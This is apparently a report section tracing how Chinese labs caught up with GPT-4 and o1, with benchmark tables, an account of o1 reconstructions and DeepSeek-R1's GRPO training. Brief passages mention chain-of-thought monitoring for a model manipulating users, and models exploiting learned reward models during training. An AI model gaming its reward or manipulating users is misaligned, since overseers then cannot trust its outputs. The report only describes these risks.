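| Model | Developer | Date | Days after GPT-4 | Training operations | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 0 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.76 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Google | 15 February 2024 | 338 | No estimate | 132.33 |
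| Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 4 March 2024 | 356 | No estimate | 126.57 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | DeepSeek | 7 May 2024 | 420 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.54 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | 23 July 2024 | 497 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.77 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 19 September 2024 | 555 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 26 December 2024 | 653 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.51 |

The 420-day lag is the 14-month gap that Epoch AI reports, the longest in its series. Epoch AI says a Chinese model "surpasses" GPT-4 at this point, but DeepSeek-V2 scored 0.22 points lower and counts as equal only under the one-point tolerance. The first Chinese model with a clearly higher score was Qwen2.5-72B, about 18 months after GPT-4.

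The true lag may also have been shorter than 14 months. Epoch AI scored no Chinese model that set a new national record between Yi-34B in November 2023, which was more than eight points behind GPT-4, and DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024. Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, from February 2024, and GLM-4 have no scores, so one of them could have matched GPT-4 without this showing in the index. Ten months, the lag implied by Zhipu's claim, is a reasonable lower limit unless one accepts Baidu's claim.

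### How much of the 14 months secrecy explains

Google and Anthropic are a useful comparison because OpenAI kept the recipe from them too, but the American chip controls did not apply to them. Anthropic took just under 12 months to match GPT-4. Google took about 11, counting to its announcement of Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Epoch AI's score for that model comes from versions released in May and September 2024. (Google had announced a larger model, Gemini Ultra, in December 2023, but it has no score.) The first Chinese match took 14 months, only two or three months longer than OpenAI's best-placed American rivals needed.

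That comparison probably understates China's disadvantage, because Anthropic and Google both started closer to GPT-4 than any publicly known Chinese lab. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and by April 2022 Google had trained its PaLM model with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, about eight times as many as Zhipu used for GLM-130B that summer.

Computing power was the most obvious Chinese weakness. GPT-4's training run took about 68 times as much computation as GLM-130B's, which lasted 58 days. On the same hardware, GPT-4 would have taken nearly 11 years. Baidu and Alibaba surely had many more chips than Zhipu, but even a company with ten times as many would have needed over a year. Zhipu, at least, could not have carried out the training run even with OpenAI's complete recipe.

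The American export controls of October 2022 made this worse, but they do not explain why no Chinese lab had tried a run of this size at the same time as OpenAI. OpenAI said that it spent eight months on safety work before the launch. From this, *GPT 4*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, infers that training ended around August 2022, before the controls. The controls also did not cut off supplies completely. Nvidia kept selling China the A800 and H800, versions with slower connections between chips, until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023.

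Chinese labs eventually matched GPT-4 with far less computation. DeepSeek-V2 used about a twentieth as many operations as GPT-4. It was a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, of which about 21 billion were active for each token. DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as many operations as GPT-4 and scored almost 11 points higher, although that score also covers an improved version from March 2025. Through the end of 2025, no Chinese model with an estimate in Epoch AI's dataset used as much computation as GPT-4.

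Such small runs would not have been enough in 2023. Falcon-180B, which a research institute in the United Arab Emirates released that September, used slightly more computation than DeepSeek-V3 later did but scored only 111.12. A lab limited to a few times 10²⁴ operations had to wait for better methods and data, or develop them itself. The chip shortage therefore delayed Chinese labs until training became efficient enough for the chips they had. Meta used 38 times as much computation as DeepSeek-V2 and matched GPT-4 eleven weeks after it, so plentiful chips did not guarantee a quick match either.

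Secrecy and scarce chips also made each other worse, because a lab that doesn't know the training recipe has to run more experiments, and with few chips it can run fewer of them at once. Knowing OpenAI's rules for choosing and mixing data, for example, would have saved DeepSeek some experiments even if it never intended to train a model as large as GPT-4.

From July 2023, anyone could read a plausible leaked outline of GPT-4's design, and Google had already published its own work on very large mixtures of experts. DeepSeek-V2 still came almost ten months after the leak. The delay is rough evidence that knowing the outline was not enough, and that the missing data and engineering details, or the missing chips, mattered more.

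The size of OpenAI's advance mattered too. GPT-4 scored nine points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Chinese labs had not yet matched when GPT-4 came out. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, scored only 2.7 points above GPT-4, and Qwen2.5-72B passed GPT-4o in a little over four months. OpenAI had published neither model's recipe, so secrecy alone cannot explain why the lag behind GPT-4 was more than three times as long as the lag behind GPT-4o.

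Withholding the recipe for GPT-4 may have gained OpenAI roughly two to six months over Google and Anthropic. A rival that already had the chips and was given the full recipe would still have needed about three months for the training run and perhaps three to six more for post-training and testing, or six to nine months in total. Google and Anthropic took 11 or 12. The gain over Chinese labs was probably no larger, because a shortage of computing power would have delayed them even with the recipe.

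## OpenAI's o1, September 2024

Chinese labs took 14 months to match GPT-4, but the first of them released a reasoning model within 65 days of OpenAI's next major closed demonstration. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the smaller o1-mini. It named the general method but withheld nearly everything needed to reproduce it. By the end of November, Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released reasoning models, and DeepSeek's and Alibaba's scored higher than o1-preview on competition mathematics.

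### What OpenAI showed

The main source on the method is OpenAI's launch post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI wrote that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the chain of thought that o1 writes before answering, and that the model had learned during this training to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and switch approach when stuck. OpenAI also called the process "highly data-efficient", which suggested to rivals that they might not need a huge set of problems.

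Two graphs in the post show accuracy on the AIME, an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. In one, accuracy rises as OpenAI spends more computation on reinforcement learning. In the other, it rises as the model spends more computation on each answer. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and the points lie close to a straight line, so over the range shown

accuracy ≈ a + b log C

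where C is the computation. Each tenfold increase in C therefore added a roughly constant number of percentage points. OpenAI put no numbers on the horizontal axes, so a reader could see that more training helped but could not work out how much training o1 had received.

On the 2024 AIME, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the first attempt. It solved 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and 93% when OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000. OpenAI's post gives GPT-4o's score as 9% in one place and 12% in another. On problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces, o1 earned a rating of 1,673, ahead of 89% of human competitors, while GPT-4o earned 808. It also outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. However, when OpenAI's human trainers compared anonymous answers, they did not prefer o1-preview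 to GPT-4o on some writing tasks.

These numbers are for o1, which the public could not yet use. The model on sale, o1-preview, solved only 44.6% of the AIME problems on the first attempt. The difference matters for judging the Chinese models that followed, because their developers mostly compared them with o1-preview.

OpenAI gave more detail about a version of o1 with extra training for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. For each problem, the system wrote many candidate programs and submitted 50, chosen using the contest's public test cases, model-generated test cases, and a learned scoring function. It scored 213 points, while choosing submissions at random would have averaged 156. Outsiders could infer that OpenAI had trained a model to judge solutions, but they could not tell whether a similar model had also supplied the reward when OpenAI trained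 o1 itself.

The post also included eight full chains of thought from o1-preview, on tasks such as breaking a cipher and solving a crossword. Those trying to match o1 studied them closely because OpenAI published no others with the launch.

### What it hid, and why

OpenAI did not disclose the weights, the base model, the number and source of the practice problems, the learning algorithm or the amount of computation. Perhaps most importantly, it did not disclose how it rewarded the model. The post leaves open whether OpenAI checked only the final answer or graded every step, and whether it searched through many partial solutions during training or simply let the model write.

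OpenAI's later statements added little. In an October talk also called *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), three OpenAI researchers again described a model that learns to break problems into sub-steps and correct errors. When OpenAI released the full o1 in December, the system card (OpenAI, 2024) repeated that the company had trained the model "with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason using chain-of-thought".

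OpenAI also hid o1's chains of thought from users, who saw only a model-written summary. Developers still paid for the hidden tokens, as Willison complained in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*. OpenAI said it hoped to monitor the raw chain for signs that a model was, for example, manipulating a user. Monitoring would work only if the model wrote freely, so OpenAI could not train the chain to follow company policy or to please readers, and it did not want to show users the unpolished result. It listed the factors in its decision as "user experience, competitive advantage, and the option to pursue the chain of thought monitoring".

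Monitoring is a good reason to leave the chain of thought alone during training, but a weaker reason to hide it, because OpenAI could have monitored the same text while users read it. Competition is a more direct reason, since thousands of raw chains would have been very useful for distillation and would have spared a rival much of the work of discovering how to produce them.

### What was already public

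Most of the individual ideas behind o1 had been published some time before its release. *O1 Replication Journey* (Qin, Li et al., 2024) surveys the work that a follower could draw on in September 2024. In 2022, researchers had shown that a language model answers arithmetic and common-sense questions better when its prompt contains examples with the intermediate steps written out. Others had found that giving a model more computation when it answers could improve results as much as making the model considerably larger.

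Researchers at Stanford had also published a way to train on this kind of reasoning. Their Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, has a model write out its reasoning and an answer for each problem in a set. It discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, fine-tunes the model on the rest, and repeats with the improved model. This is a simple form of reinforcement learning, with a reward of one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one.

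A third group of papers dealt with rewarding each step of a solution, using a process reward model to score the steps. These scores can locate an error in the second line of a twenty-line proof, which a reward based on the final answer cannot do. OpenAI researchers had released PRM800K, a large set of human judgements on individual steps, for training such models. Later work avoided the human labour by completing a partial solution many times and counting how often the completions reached the right answer.

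Published work had not shown that the approach would keep working with far more computation. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), a survey from Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found only small-scale tests of how a language model improves over repeated rounds of such training. OpenAI's graph of accuracy against training computation was therefore new evidence, even to someone who had read all the papers.

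The press had also been reporting on the project for almost ten months. In November 2023, in the week OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, Reuters' *OpenAI's latest breakthrough a threat to humanity, board heard* (2023) described an internal project called Q*. An anonymous source said that it could solve mathematics problems at primary-school level and that this success had made researchers very optimistic. Reuters could not verify this. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* relayed further reporting that Sutskever had started a project in 2021 to give language models more time and computation to answer.

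In July 2024, Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI working on new reasoning technology under code name ‘Strawberry’* (2024) reported that Strawberry was the new name for Q*, that it was a specialised form of post-training, and that a source had likened it to STaR. Two sources had watched OpenAI staff demonstrate Q* on science and mathematics questions that were beyond any commercial model. *OpenAI Races to Launch ‘Strawberry’ Reasoning AI to Boost Chatbot Business* (Woo, Palazzolo and Efrati) then reported that OpenAI hoped to launch it that autumn. On the day of the launch, *OpenAI releases o1 model with human-like reasoning* (Metz, 2024) identified o1 as Strawberry.

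An attentive rival thus had a fair description of the method two months before the demonstration. DeepSeek's reply came 69 days after the demonstration, but a little over four months after the July story and almost a year after the first report on Q*. The reports were vague and anonymously sourced, though, and a lab would have taken a considerable risk by reorganising its research around them.

### A reconstruction with reasoning trees

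Qin and colleagues, most of them at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, began trying to reproduce o1 as soon as it came out and published their first report in October. They said at the outset that they did not expect to match o1 and wanted to record their attempts, including failures, so that others could avoid repeating them.

Qin and colleagues began with OpenAI's eight examples of o1's reasoning. The chains of thought ranged from 510 tokens for the safety example to 18,751 for the mathematics example, and were generally longer for harder tasks. Words such as "wait" and "alternatively" marked points where o1 rechecked a result or tried another approach. Two doctoral students in mathematics mapped the longest chain step by step. From this analysis, Qin and colleagues guessed that o1 had learned from complete explorations, including the wrong turns and corrections. They called this "journey learning",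 as opposed to "shortcut learning" from clean solutions.

They then had to produce such explorations. They considered having two models debate each other and paying people to write down everything they thought, but their main experiment used a reasoning tree. The problem is the root, each branch is a possible next step, and a path from root to tip is an attempted solution. A seven-billion-parameter mathematics model from DeepSeek, fine-tuned to write numbered steps, proposed the branches. If the model proposes w steps at every point, the tree has w^D steps at depth D, which for w = 3 and D = 10 is 59,049, too many to be practical. So they kept only the K best steps after each round, which limits the total number generated to about wKD. With K = 3, that would be about 90 steps.

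This pruning requires a way to recognise bad steps. The group tried several process reward models and found that OpenAI's o1-mini was the best. On one of their two tests, it had an F1 score (a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed errors and false alarms) of 0.855, compared with 0.735 for the best open model. The group's reconstruction of o1 therefore relied on paid access to o1-mini, a closed model from the same family.

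A program turned each tree into training text by walking through it, going down some wrong branches, recording why they were wrong, and returning to the path that led to the answer. The raw text read badly and gave poor results in training, so GPT-4o rewrote it as a continuous train of thought. The group fine-tuned two versions of the small DeepSeek model on the resulting 327 examples and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same versions on the clean solutions from the same trees. The table gives accuracy on 500 competition problems from the MATH collection.

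| Training | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 327 examples | 37.2% | 29.0% |
| Clean solutions only | 38.6% | 34.8% |
| Explorations with wrong turns | 47.0% | 42.8% |
| Explorations, then preference training | 47.2% | 44.0% |

An improvement of eight points from so few examples is impressive, and the comparison is reasonably fair because both kinds of text came from the same trees, though some of the gain may have come from GPT-4o's rewriting. One of the group's sample answers shows the behaviour they were trying to produce. The trained model makes an arithmetic slip while solving for an unknown, finds that the last term of the polynomial does not match, and goes back to fix the slip. But o1-preview scored 85.5% on MATH, so the group had reproduced the style of o1's reasoning and a small part of its ability.

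### A roadmap built on search

In December, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, including Qiu Xipeng, whose group had built the chatbot MOSS, published a much broader attempt to work out how o1 was made. They drew on OpenAI's statements and several hundred earlier papers, and ran no experiments of their own. They divided the problem into four parts: giving the model basic reasoning habits, designing a reward, searching for good solutions, and learning from what the search finds. They based the last two on AlphaGo Zero, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go by alternating between searching for strong moves and training its network to predict them.

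For mathematics and programming, they thought OpenAI had probably rewarded individual steps. They described a way to do this without changing which behaviour is best overall, known as potential-based reward shaping:

F(s, a) = r(s, a) + γφ(s′) − φ(s)

r is the original reward for taking step a from the partial solution s, s′ is the partial solution after that step, and γ discounts later rewards. The function φ estimates how promising a partial solution is, for example by its chance of leading to the right answer. The model is immediately rewarded for a step that improves the chances and penalized for one that harms them. Over a whole solution with γ = 1, the φ terms cancel except at the two ends, so the model cannot gain extra reward by moving back and forth between good and bad partial solutions.

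Zeng, Cheng and colleagues guessed that OpenAI had used some form of tree search during training, when it could explore many branches at once and check them by running code or comparing answers. They thought that when answering a user, o1 instead wrote a single long chain of reasoning and revised it as it went, because the eight published examples read that way, branching would take a lot of compute, and searching hard against an imperfect scoring method can make answers worse. For the learning stage, they suggested that OpenAI had first fine-tuned the model on the best solutions and then switched to an algorithm such as PPO, which also learns from failures.

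They were right about the single long chain, as far as later published work can show. But both academic groups put more weight on step-level rewards than the followers turned out to need. The methods that DeepSeek and Moonshot published in January 2025 used neither those rewards nor tree search. The mistake was understandable, since OpenAI had released PRM800K and its launch post mentioned learned scoring functions twice. A vague disclosure can delay followers by making a wrong approach look likely.

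Other outsiders were just as divided. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues compared ten open attempts to reproduce o1 and listed no reinforcement learning for four of them. Two of those, g1 and Thinking Claude, only instructed an existing model to reflect on its answers. The computation required was part of the problem. One earlier project that combined tree search with preference training had needed up to a week for a single set of mathematics problems, mostly because the search was slow. Few university groups could have tested the competing theories at close to OpenAI's scale.

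### The previews of November 2024

Companies with strong base models and more chips were making faster progress. Moonshot AI, the Beijing start-up behind the chatbot Kimi, presented k0-math on 16 November. Moonshot said the model beat both o1-mini and o1-preview on three sets of Chinese entrance-exam questions and a set of introductory competition problems, according to Global Times' *Chinese AI start-up unveils latest reasoning model comparable to OpenAI o1 series* (2024). On two harder sets, OMNI-MATH and AIME, k0-math reached 90% and 83% of o1-mini's best scores. Moonshot ran these tests itself, and the model only did mathematics. The company admitted that k0-math struggled with some geometry, could overthink a question as simple as 1 + 1, and needed to generalise better.

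DeepSeek followed on 20 November with DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview, which anyone could try on its website, with a limit of 50 messages a day. DeepSeek (2024) claimed that the model matched o1-preview on AIME and MATH, and showed users its full chain of thought. The company also published its own version of one of OpenAI's graphs. According to *Reasoning Revealed*, accuracy on AIME rose from 21% with fewer than 1,000 tokens of reasoning to 66.7% with more than 100,000. However, DeepSeek was nearly as secretive as OpenAI about the training. Maginative's *Chinese AI lab DeepSeek challenges OpenAI with new reasoning model* noted that the company had shared no model card or detailed account of the architecture.

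Marco-o1, one of Alibaba's two responses to o1, appeared in the same week as DeepSeek's preview. It was an openly described research project, closer to the academic reconstructions of o1 than to a competitor. Its developers fine-tuned a model on a public set of long reasoning examples and on new ones generated by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many continuations and spends more effort on the promising ones. They also found that asking the model to reflect after each step made the search more effective.

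Alibaba's main model team, Qwen, produced the stronger QwQ-32B-Preview. Willison (2024), in *QwQ*, recorded its appearance on 27 November and called it clearly inspired by o1. The formal announcement came a day later. The model had 32.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on a good home computer, and Alibaba let anyone download the weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* pointed out that Alibaba did not release everything needed to repeat the training.

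The table compares the two strongest previews' scores with those OpenAI reported for its own models. The QwQ figures come from the newsletter item *Qwen’s QwQ-32B-Preview packs a big punch*.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | QwQ-32B-Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 44.6% | 74.4% | 52.5% | 50% |
| MATH | 85.5% | 94.8% | 91.6% | Over 90% |
| GPQA | 73.3% | 77.3% | Below o1-preview | 65% |
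| Codeforces rating | 1,258 | 1,673 | 1,450 | No score |

The parity lag behind o1-preview was 69 days on both AIME and MATH. Neither model had caught up with o1-preview on GPQA, and neither had matched the o1 scores that OpenAI published in September.

### Doubts about the match

Several people suspected that the Chinese models were good at little besides the tests their developers had chosen. In the LessWrong thread *DeepSeek beats o1-preview on math, ties on coding; will release weights*, the original poster wrote that Chinese companies tuned their models to benchmarks more than the leading Western ones, but thought DeepSeek had a fairly clean record. One commenter spent the day testing DeepSeek's preview and found it level with o1-preview on high-school competition mathematics but worse than the original GPT-4 at understanding a short story. One person's experiments are limited evidence,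 but they agree with the published scores, which were best in mathematics and weaker in science and logic puzzles. QwQ's developers admitted to similar weaknesses, saying that it could switch languages without warning, get stuck in loops and struggle with common-sense reasoning.

The scores were also less comparable than they appear in the table. DeepSeek credited GPT-4o with 76.6% on MATH, while OpenAI's o1 post gave the same model 60.3%. That 16-point difference is much larger than DeepSeek's six-point lead over o1-preview. The Codeforces ratings also differed, with o1-preview rated 1,428 in DeepSeek's comparison and 1,258 by OpenAI. On AIME, DeepSeek's eight-point lead was little more than one problem on a 15-question paper. The results support the claim that the previews were about as good as o1-preview at competition mathematics, but not that they were better.

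A deeper objection was that the Chinese labs might not have found the same method as OpenAI. In another LessWrong thread, *New o1-like model QwQ beats Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only 32B*, a commenter observed that OpenAI had published graphs showing accuracy rising with both longer reasoning and more training, while DeepSeek had published only the first and Alibaba neither. The commenter reasoned that the new models might only have learned to use abilities their base models already had. More training would then soon stop helping, and R1 and QwQ could have very different prospects from o1 despite looking similar. The commenter allowed that o1 might level off in the same way. The doubt was fair in November, when DeepSeek and Alibaba had disclosed so little, and the release of DeepSeek-R1 would test it within two months.

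The Decoder also cautioned that the Chinese labs had matched a preview, since OpenAI had not yet released the full o1 and nobody outside the company knew the full model's limits.

### Why the American rivals came later

OpenAI's American competitors did not know its method either, and most took longer to release a reasoning model. Google was first, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking in December 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and Anthropic followed in February 2025.

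| Developer | Model | Date | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | k0-math | 16 November 2024 | 65 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Alibaba | Marco-o1 | Late November 2024 | About 70 |
| Alibaba | QwQ-32B-Preview | 27 November 2024 | 76 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 158 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

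Google and Anthropic had matched GPT-4 two or three months before the first Chinese lab did, but three Chinese companies were ahead of them in following o1. This doesn't mean the Chinese companies understood the method sooner. Reuters had reported in July 2024 that Google, Meta and Microsoft were already experimenting with ways to improve reasoning, and Anthropic, if a word-of-mouth report is right, had a working reproduction of o1 months before it had a product. The Chinese previews were narrow and admittedly unfinished. Anthropic waited until it could offer reasoning within a general-purpose model, which takes longer.

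The Chinese companies had also started early. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said in an interview published by KrASIA, *Scaling law remains valid, but priorities are shifting, says Moonshot AI founder*, that his company had worked on reinforcement learning "from early on". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but 65 days is very little time to start such a project, train a model and launch it. As with Zhipu's first chatbot, the first-reply lag probably covers only the last part of the work.

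Yang also said that a shortage of chips was less of a handicap than it had been with GPT-4, because post-training was starting from a much lower base than pretraining. He expected that computing power would not become the bottleneck for a long time and that new ideas would matter more until then, which he thought gave Moonshot an advantage. DeepSeek and Alibaba were in the same position, since both had spent 2024 building good base models and could now add reasoning without another training run on the scale of GPT-4.

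## DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5, January 2025

In November 2024, outsiders could not tell whether DeepSeek had found OpenAI's method or had only taught an existing model to write longer responses. DeepSeek answered most of that question on 20 January 2025, when it released the finished model, DeepSeek-R1, with its weights and a paper on the training. On the same day, Moonshot AI announced its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, and described its method. Both companies had relied on reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

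*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two models. R1-Zero was an experiment to see how far reinforcement learning could go with no example solutions, and R1 was the version meant for the public. Nature published a peer-reviewed account, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025. DeepSeek's January 2026 revision of the original paper gives the number of practice problems, many of the settings and the cost.

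### Rewarding only the answer

DeepSeek started R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind the V3 chatbot it had released on 26 December. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek used a one-paragraph template to prompt it to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between a pair of markers. Guo and colleagues left out advice on how to solve a problem, such as an instruction to check the working, to see what the training would produce without it.

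A program set the reward by fixed rules. For a mathematics problem, it compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code on test cases. A second reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between set markers. Neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was sound. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models like the one OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, because it had found that a model may learn to exploit their errors during a long training run.

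DeepSeek's collection of reasoning problems contained about 26,000 mathematics problems, 25,000 programming tasks, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. It included no mathematical proofs, because a program cannot easily check them. The total of about 88,000 problems is small, which fits OpenAI's remark that the training process behind o1 was highly data-efficient.

DeepSeek had to work to make the rewards reliable. For example, programming-contest sites do not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an earlier model write programs to generate tests for 7,655 contest problems. DeepSeek discarded tests that known correct solutions failed, then selected tests that caught known wrong solutions.

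### How GRPO works

A reward of 1 means little without a baseline, which is the score the model would normally get on that question. PPO, the algorithm OpenAI said it used to train ChatGPT, gets this baseline from a second network called a value model or critic, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. The critic has to predict the final reward from a partial answer, which is especially hard with a reasoning model because the model may reverse itself a thousand tokens later.

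DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead, which takes its baseline from the model's other answers to the same question. For each question, the model writes a group of G answers. Each answer i receives a reward rᵢ, and the program converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model answers a question four times and gets it right only on the third attempt. The mean reward is 0.25, and the standard deviation is √((3 × 0.25² + 0.75²) / 4), or 0.433.

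| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Second (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| Third (right) | 1 | 0.75 | 1.73 |
| Fourth (wrong) | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The update makes the third answer more probable and the others less. If three of the four had been right, each right answer would have had an advantage of only 0.58, and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success on a hard question therefore gets a larger advantage than a routine one on an easy question. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the group provides no signal about correctness. The practice problems therefore have to be ones the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong.

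For the update, let ρᵢ be the probability of answer i under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The training program raises the group average of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

where clip keeps ρᵢ between the two limits. If ε is 0.2, making the third answer 20% more probable brings its first term to 1.2 × 1.73, or 2.08. Making it 30% more probable would bring ρᵢAᵢ to 2.25, but the formula takes the smaller value, which stays at 2.08. The program has no reason to push further, so a single batch of answers cannot pull the model too far. (The choice of ε matters: DeepSeek got better results with a wide clipping range.)

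The term D penalises drift from a reference model. It is defined as D = x − log x − 1, where x is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the adjusted model. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. OpenAI had penalised InstructGPT's drift from the same starting model throughout training. In a run on a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek set β to just 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 updates, so the model could gradually move far from where it began. Each update in that run used 16 answers to each of 32 questions.

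DeepSeek had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced it to save memory while training a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model. GRPO raised the model's score on MATH from 46.8% to 51.7% and on GSM8K from 82.9% to 88.2%. These gains were useful but much smaller than the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

GRPO was probably not essential to R1. When Guo and colleagues compared it with PPO on a smaller model, PPO did much worse with a common default setting but nearly caught up after tuning. A follower that had stayed with PPO could probably have trained a reasoning model too, but it would have needed more memory and more tuning runs, which matters to a lab with few chips.

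### The missing graph

At the start of training, R1-Zero solved 15.6% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, averaged over repeated attempts. By the end it solved 77.9%, compared with the 74.4% that OpenAI had reported for o1 in September 2024. Nature Asia gives the same final score for the journal version, but DeepSeek's first version of the paper reported 71.0%, which would put R1-Zero slightly behind o1.

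DeepSeek's graph of this rise provided the evidence missing in November, when a LessWrong commenter suspected that the new Chinese models merely used abilities their base models already had. R1-Zero kept improving over thousands of updates and improved most on hard problems. Its accuracy on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels rose from about 55% to 90%, while its accuracy on the three easiest quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there.

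The model's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although DeepSeek had not rewarded length. Words such as "mistake", "verify" and "however" became five to seven times as frequent. The word "wait", which the Shanghai group had noticed in o1's published reasoning, was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between updates 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after update 8,000. An intermediate version stopped partway through some algebra, wrote that it was having an "aha moment" and started the problem again.

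Guo and colleagues' explanation is close to what the commenter had suspected. They credit much of the result to the base model, whose pretraining text contained a great deal of mathematics and code, and therefore many worked solutions. In their account, the base model could already produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning found the good ones and made them more likely. But the feared early plateau, well short of o1, did not occur.

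### Turning R1-Zero into R1

R1-Zero was a poor product because its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, and the model often ignored instructions about the form of an answer. DeepSeek therefore went back to V3-Base and trained R1 in four stages.

In the first stage, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand long solutions. It collected many of these from R1-Zero, keeping only readable ones with correct answers. Annotators rewrote some in a more natural, first-person style, DeepSeek used its V3 chatbot to rewrite others to match, and people checked the results. Guo and colleagues say they did this mainly to please users. They caution that the lively tone of R1's reasoning reflects these choices and does not show that the model thinks like a person.

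The second stage was reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, as with R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language. In a test on a smaller model, the language reward slightly lowered programming scores, but DeepSeek kept it to make the output more readable.

In the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model attempt a large set of problems many times and kept about 600,000 correct, readable solutions. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, translation and factual questions, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the combined set.

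The last stage was another round of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning problems and everyday requests. DeepSeek used learned reward models for the everyday requests because a program can't grade responses such as essays. It limited their use to a few hundred updates because, in one experiment, the reward model's score had kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming.

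Guo and colleagues tested the model after every stage. Their benchmarks included IF-Eval, which measures whether a model follows instructions, and AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of a reference model.

| Version | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | IF-Eval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 1,444 | 46.6% | 24.7% |
| After the first examples | 59.0% | 1,534 | 71.7% | 50.1% |
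| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 72.0% | 55.8% |
| After the 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 2,029 | 83.3% | 87.6% |

The four-stage process left R1's competition mathematics score less than two points above R1-Zero's, after the first stage had lowered it by nearly 19. It mainly improved readability, instruction following and general usefulness. Programming was the exception, with R1's Codeforces rating almost 600 points above R1-Zero's. The last stage added 283 of those points, although Guo and colleagues describe its gains in mathematics and code as marginal.

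The method that reproduced o1's mathematics scores was thus to take a strong base model, give it problems with checkable answers, and reward correct answers over thousands of updates. Most of what OpenAI had withheld fits in one sentence, although getting it to work on a model with 671 billion parameters was much harder.

### How close R1 came to o1

DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of OpenAI's o1 dated 17 December 2024. It took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because OpenAI's service was difficult to use from mainland China.

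| Test | o1 | R1-Zero | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 96.4% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 2,061 | 1,444 | 2,029 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 63.4% | 50.0% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 48.9% | 43.2% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 61.7% | 12.2% | 53.3% |
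| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.7% | 75.8% | 71.5% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 47.0% | 30.3% | 30.1% |

R1's lead over o1 on AIME is much less than one problem, so it is best treated as a tie. The two also effectively tied on MATH-500 and on Codeforces, where R1 finished ahead of 96.3% of human competitors and o1 ahead of 96.6%. R1 was clearly weaker at recalling facts and editing code. On GPQA, it scored below even the 73.3% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. Oddly, R1-Zero did better on GPQA than the finished R1.

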